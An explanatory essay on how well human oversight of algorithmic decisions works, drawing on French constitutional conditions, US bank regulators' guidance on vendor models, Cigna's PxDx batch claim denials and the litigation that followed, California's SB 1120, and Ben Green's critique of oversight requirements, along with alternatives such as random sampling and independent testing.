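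France comes closest to banning systems because nobody understands them. In 2018 its parliament allowed public authorities to base individual decisions solely on an algorithm, and members of the opposition challenged the law. The Conseil constitutionnel (2018), the country's Constitutional Council, upheld it on 12 June 2018, but on the understanding that authorities would observe strict conditions:

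- The decision must mention the algorithm, and the authority must describe its main characteristics to the person on request. If it can't do so without revealing a protected secret, it may not use the algorithm as the sole basis.
- The algorithm may not process sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin.
- The person can appeal to the authority, which may not rely exclusively on the algorithm when it decides the appeal.
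- The authority must master the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain, in detail and intelligibly, how it applied the algorithm to the person.

The Conseil constitutionnel concluded from the duty of mastery that an authority can't base a decision solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the authority's control and validation. These conditions address two of the five causes, since an authority also can't rely solely on a product whose vendor keeps its workings secret or on a model that nobody at the authority can explain.

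The legislators who added the duty to explain wanted to go further. Their amendment in the Assemblée nationale gives deep learning as an example of algorithms that the administration no longer controls and can't explain. But a deep-learning model that an authority trains once, tests and then leaves unchanged does not revise its own rules, so it might escape the specific ban. The authority would still have to explain each result, which could be just as hard.

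The French conditions have a larger gap because they apply only to decisions based solely on an algorithm. An authority that adds an official to sign the decisions can call them "partially automated" and avoid the conditions. France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits (2025), reports that court rulings and research have raised doubts about how substantial the human involvement in such decisions is. Complaints to the ombudsman also suggest systemic problems, especially with Affelnet, an online procedure for allocating school places.

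### When use may continue with other controls

In their April 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve and other US bank regulators accept that a vendor may withhold a model's code, data or methodology from the bank that buys it, but the principles of model risk management still apply. The bank should learn what it can about the model's design and development data, have its own staff or outsiders validate the model, and keep comparing its outputs with actual outcomes. Where the theory behind a model is impractical to evaluate, the bank can compare the model with others.

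Suppose a vendor's secret model estimates a 2% chance of default for a group of borrowers, but 3% of them default. The bank can raise the model's estimates for that group by half without knowing why they were too low. The regulators call this kind of correction an overlay.

The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reads the guidance as covering models that a bank is unable to validate. The regulators neither expressly permit such models nor tell banks to stop using them. They rely on the bank's interest in avoiding losses, which is reasonable for loans it grants but gives little protection to an applicant whom the model wrongly refuses. The FDA instead keeps software subject to device regulation if clinicians can't independently review the basis of its advice.

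### Cigna's batch denials

In one well-documented case, human review was nominal even though the system was easy to understand. In March 2023, ProPublica and the news service The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", which the US health insurer Cigna used to review bills for care patients had already received. The system compared each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considered it appropriate. If the patient's diagnosis was not on the list, the claim went to a Cigna doctor for denial. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds.

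Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022 Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors did not see patients' records and signed the denials in batches, and one doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

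The reviewers lacked the patient's file and the time to read it, so more training would not have helped. They were licensed doctors, and a list of matching codes is not hard to understand. Five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours, or nearly 80 doctors working full time for the two months. Alan Muney, the former executive who helped create the system, said that manual review would have meant hiring many more doctors.

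One of the patients, Nick van Terheyden, was a physician. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records did not show an earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer read his records and overturned the decision seven months after the test. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal.

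Cigna disputes much of this. It called the reporting biased and incomplete, and says it designed PxDx to speed up payment. In the lawsuit that followed, it says in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and that its doctors considered the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a denial. Cigna (2025) also denies, in its answer to the complaint, that PxDx is an "algorithm".

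Reviewers who do read the files can come under pressure too. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, a doctor who checked cases prepared by Cigna's nurses. She found wrong names, wrong body parts and wrong diseases. One nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation, and Day's correction prevented an almost certain denial. She says her managers told her to work faster and put her on a performance improvement plan. Day was checking people's work rather than a machine's, but an employer that counts only finished cases will discourage careful review of either.

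### The lawsuit and SB 1120

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in 2023. Their health plans provided that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors had done so because they used the PxDx algorithm. Judge Dale Drozd rejected this argument on 31 March 2025. He found that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the plan (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025).

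The judge let some plaintiffs pursue claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition but dismissed their claims for the denied benefits. He also dismissed three of the six plaintiffs because Cigna said PxDx had not handled their claims. Patients can find it difficult to prove otherwise, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*. The French requirement that a decision mention the algorithm would spare them that problem.

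The judge has not yet decided whether the allegations are true. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). In it, both sides proposed a timetable that runs until March 2027 just for the arguments on whether the case can proceed as a class action. A similar case is under way in Connecticut. The reasoning so far depends largely on what the plaintiffs' plans promised, so even if the plaintiffs win, it might not apply to an insurer whose plans are worded differently.

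California's legislature acted before the judge did, passing SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect on 1 January 2025, according to Cohen Healthcare Law's *California’s “Physicians Make Decisions Act” Regulates the Use of AI*. An analysis for the California Assembly shows that the act's competence requirement was already in state law, which assigned medical necessity decisions to a licensed physician or another licensed professional "competent to evaluate specific clinical issues". SB 1120 adds that software may not itself deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The professional must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

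This makes the worst kind of nominal review much easier to prove. If an insurer's log shows that the doctor never opened the patient's file, two inspectors would agree that she did not consider its contents. A record that she opened it proves less, because she may have closed it after two seconds. *California SB 1120* (2024) sets a maximum of 72 hours for decisions on urgent care, but no minimum time for a review. It also doesn't cover health plans that employers fund themselves, which federal law largely shields from state insurance rules.

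### Green's case against oversight requirements

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. It examines 41 policies. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some emphasise that officials are free to disregard an algorithm, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful".

Green argues that all of them assume an ability that people mostly lack. In the research he reviews, people struggle to judge how accurate an algorithm is, override it at the wrong times, and do not reliably improve when they receive explanations. (Later experiments with doctors and recruiters fit this picture, though very experienced radiologists did better.)

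He then argues that a safeguard that doesn't work is worse than none, because it makes flawed systems easier to adopt. An agency can answer doubts about its fraud model by pointing to the caseworker who reviews the flags, and the vendor can say its product only gives advice. If the caseworker can't evaluate the flags, the public bears the risks of automation with a false sense of security.

Green would therefore reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for this kind of decision at all and give evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could proceed only after democratic approval. The benefits agency would have to test whether its caseworkers, with their actual screens and workloads, can tell wrong flags from correct ones. If they can't, it would have to redesign the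 oversight, give up the model, or justify the model without relying on the caseworkers.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist M. C. Elish compares the human operator of such a system to the part of a car that deforms in a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, the operator can take the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it, even though the operator may have had little control over what happened.

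In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little to keep them from growing complacent. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was clearly at fault, but Uber had given her a job in which inattention was predictable.

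A competence requirement could strengthen this effect. If the caseworker's file contains a certificate and a job description that gives her the power to override the system, her employer can present a wrong decision as her personal failure. According to Sterz and colleagues' account, she would not be morally responsible if she saw only a score, but a disciplinary panel might not consider anything beyond the file.

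### What a weak overseer can still do

Overseers who can't properly evaluate a system may still be worth having because they can deter misconduct. A company may hesitate to issue absurd decisions if a professional has to sign them and could refuse. At Cigna, requiring a signature evidently did not prevent mass denials. Deterrence probably depends on whether anyone checks the reviewers, and Cigna's monthly scorecards measured only how many cases they had cleared.

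Overseers can also catch gross errors. Day could see that a newborn's case was in the mother's name without knowing how the nurses had reached their conclusions. Similarly, an overseer who reads the file can spot a duplicate claim or a misplaced decimal point, even if the model is opaque and usually outperforms her. This benefit is modest and depends on her having the file.

People affected by a decision also need to be able to contest it with a human reviewer. Van Terheyden needed a person who would read his test result and could order the insurer to pay, not an explanation of PxDx. Human review is particularly useful because the affected person often has information that the system lacks, such as that two employers reported the same income. But the right to contest a decision helps only people who use it, and Cigna expected that 95% of patients would not contest theirs.

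These are good reasons to keep a human reviewer, but they don't fully answer Green's objection to using the reviewer to justify the system. For example, if a fraud model is biased, having a caseworker who catches misplaced decimal points doesn't make it acceptable.

A better objection to Green is that an agency may keep a worse manual process for years if the burden of proof falls only on the new system. Agencies rarely have to prove that officials decide well without an algorithm, and in the Joint Research Centre's experiment professionals discriminated when they decided without AI. Green's proposal could meet this objection by asking for evidence that the algorithm and its overseers together do better than the current process. Agencies could show this more easily than they could show that overseers catch most errors, but an accurate system would also pass if its overseers added nothing.

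### Substitutes for evaluating single outputs

If nobody can judge individual outputs, an organisation can still monitor outcomes by comparing the system's predictions with results. This works even when the vendor is secretive or the model is opaque. Appeals are the easiest source of results but a poor one, because they miss every error that nobody contests. If 10% of Cigna's 300,000 denials were wrong, and patients appealed 5% of those, appeals would miss 28,500 of the 30,000 wrongful denials.

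A random sample of denied claims would give a far better estimate of how many denials were wrong. If independent doctors read 400 randomly chosen files and found 40 wrongful denials, the true share would very probably be within about three percentage points of 10%. At 15 minutes per file, this would take 100 hours, roughly as long as Cigna's doctors reportedly took to review all 300,000 claims. The insurer would learn more from the same amount of work, although it would still have to reopen the other denials to help those patients. Sampling may not help where nobody can establish the right answer, as with refused loans.

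Independent testing can take place before the system affects anyone. The testers need access to the system and cases with known answers, but not the vendor's code. They can also compare the system's accuracy with that of the people who do the job now, which is useful if the system may outperform them. But if a system makes no mistakes in 300 test cases, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 1,000 wrong decisions a year for an agency that makes 100,000. A test also cannot show whether a particular decision is right, so it would not satisfy the French duty to explain how an algorithm was applied to an individual.

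Second reviewers are a popular safeguard, and the AI Act requires them for some biometric systems. If two reviewers work independently and each catches half of the errors, together they catch 75%. If both see only the same score, they will tend to miss the same errors, and the second may add almost nothing. A second reviewer is most useful if she knows or sees something different from the first, for instance if she makes her own decision before looking at the system's output. A second review also doubles the work, so it is unsuitable for an organisation that already has too few people.

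Narrowing the system's use is often the most reliable option, because fewer decisions then need an overseer. An insurer could let software approve claims automatically but require a doctor to read the file before every refusal. Wrong approvals would cost the insurer money, but they would not leave a patient with a bill, and the doctors would have fewer cases to read. If the insurer can't afford to have doctors read all the refusals, it could pay the smaller claims without review.

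Cigna used to do that for a test of the autonomic nervous system. In 2014, it estimated that adding the test to PxDx would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Former executives told ProPublica that an insurer could spend a few hundred dollars processing a denial the usual way, with a nurse and a doctor. At that price, reviewing the claims that way would have cost more than it saved.
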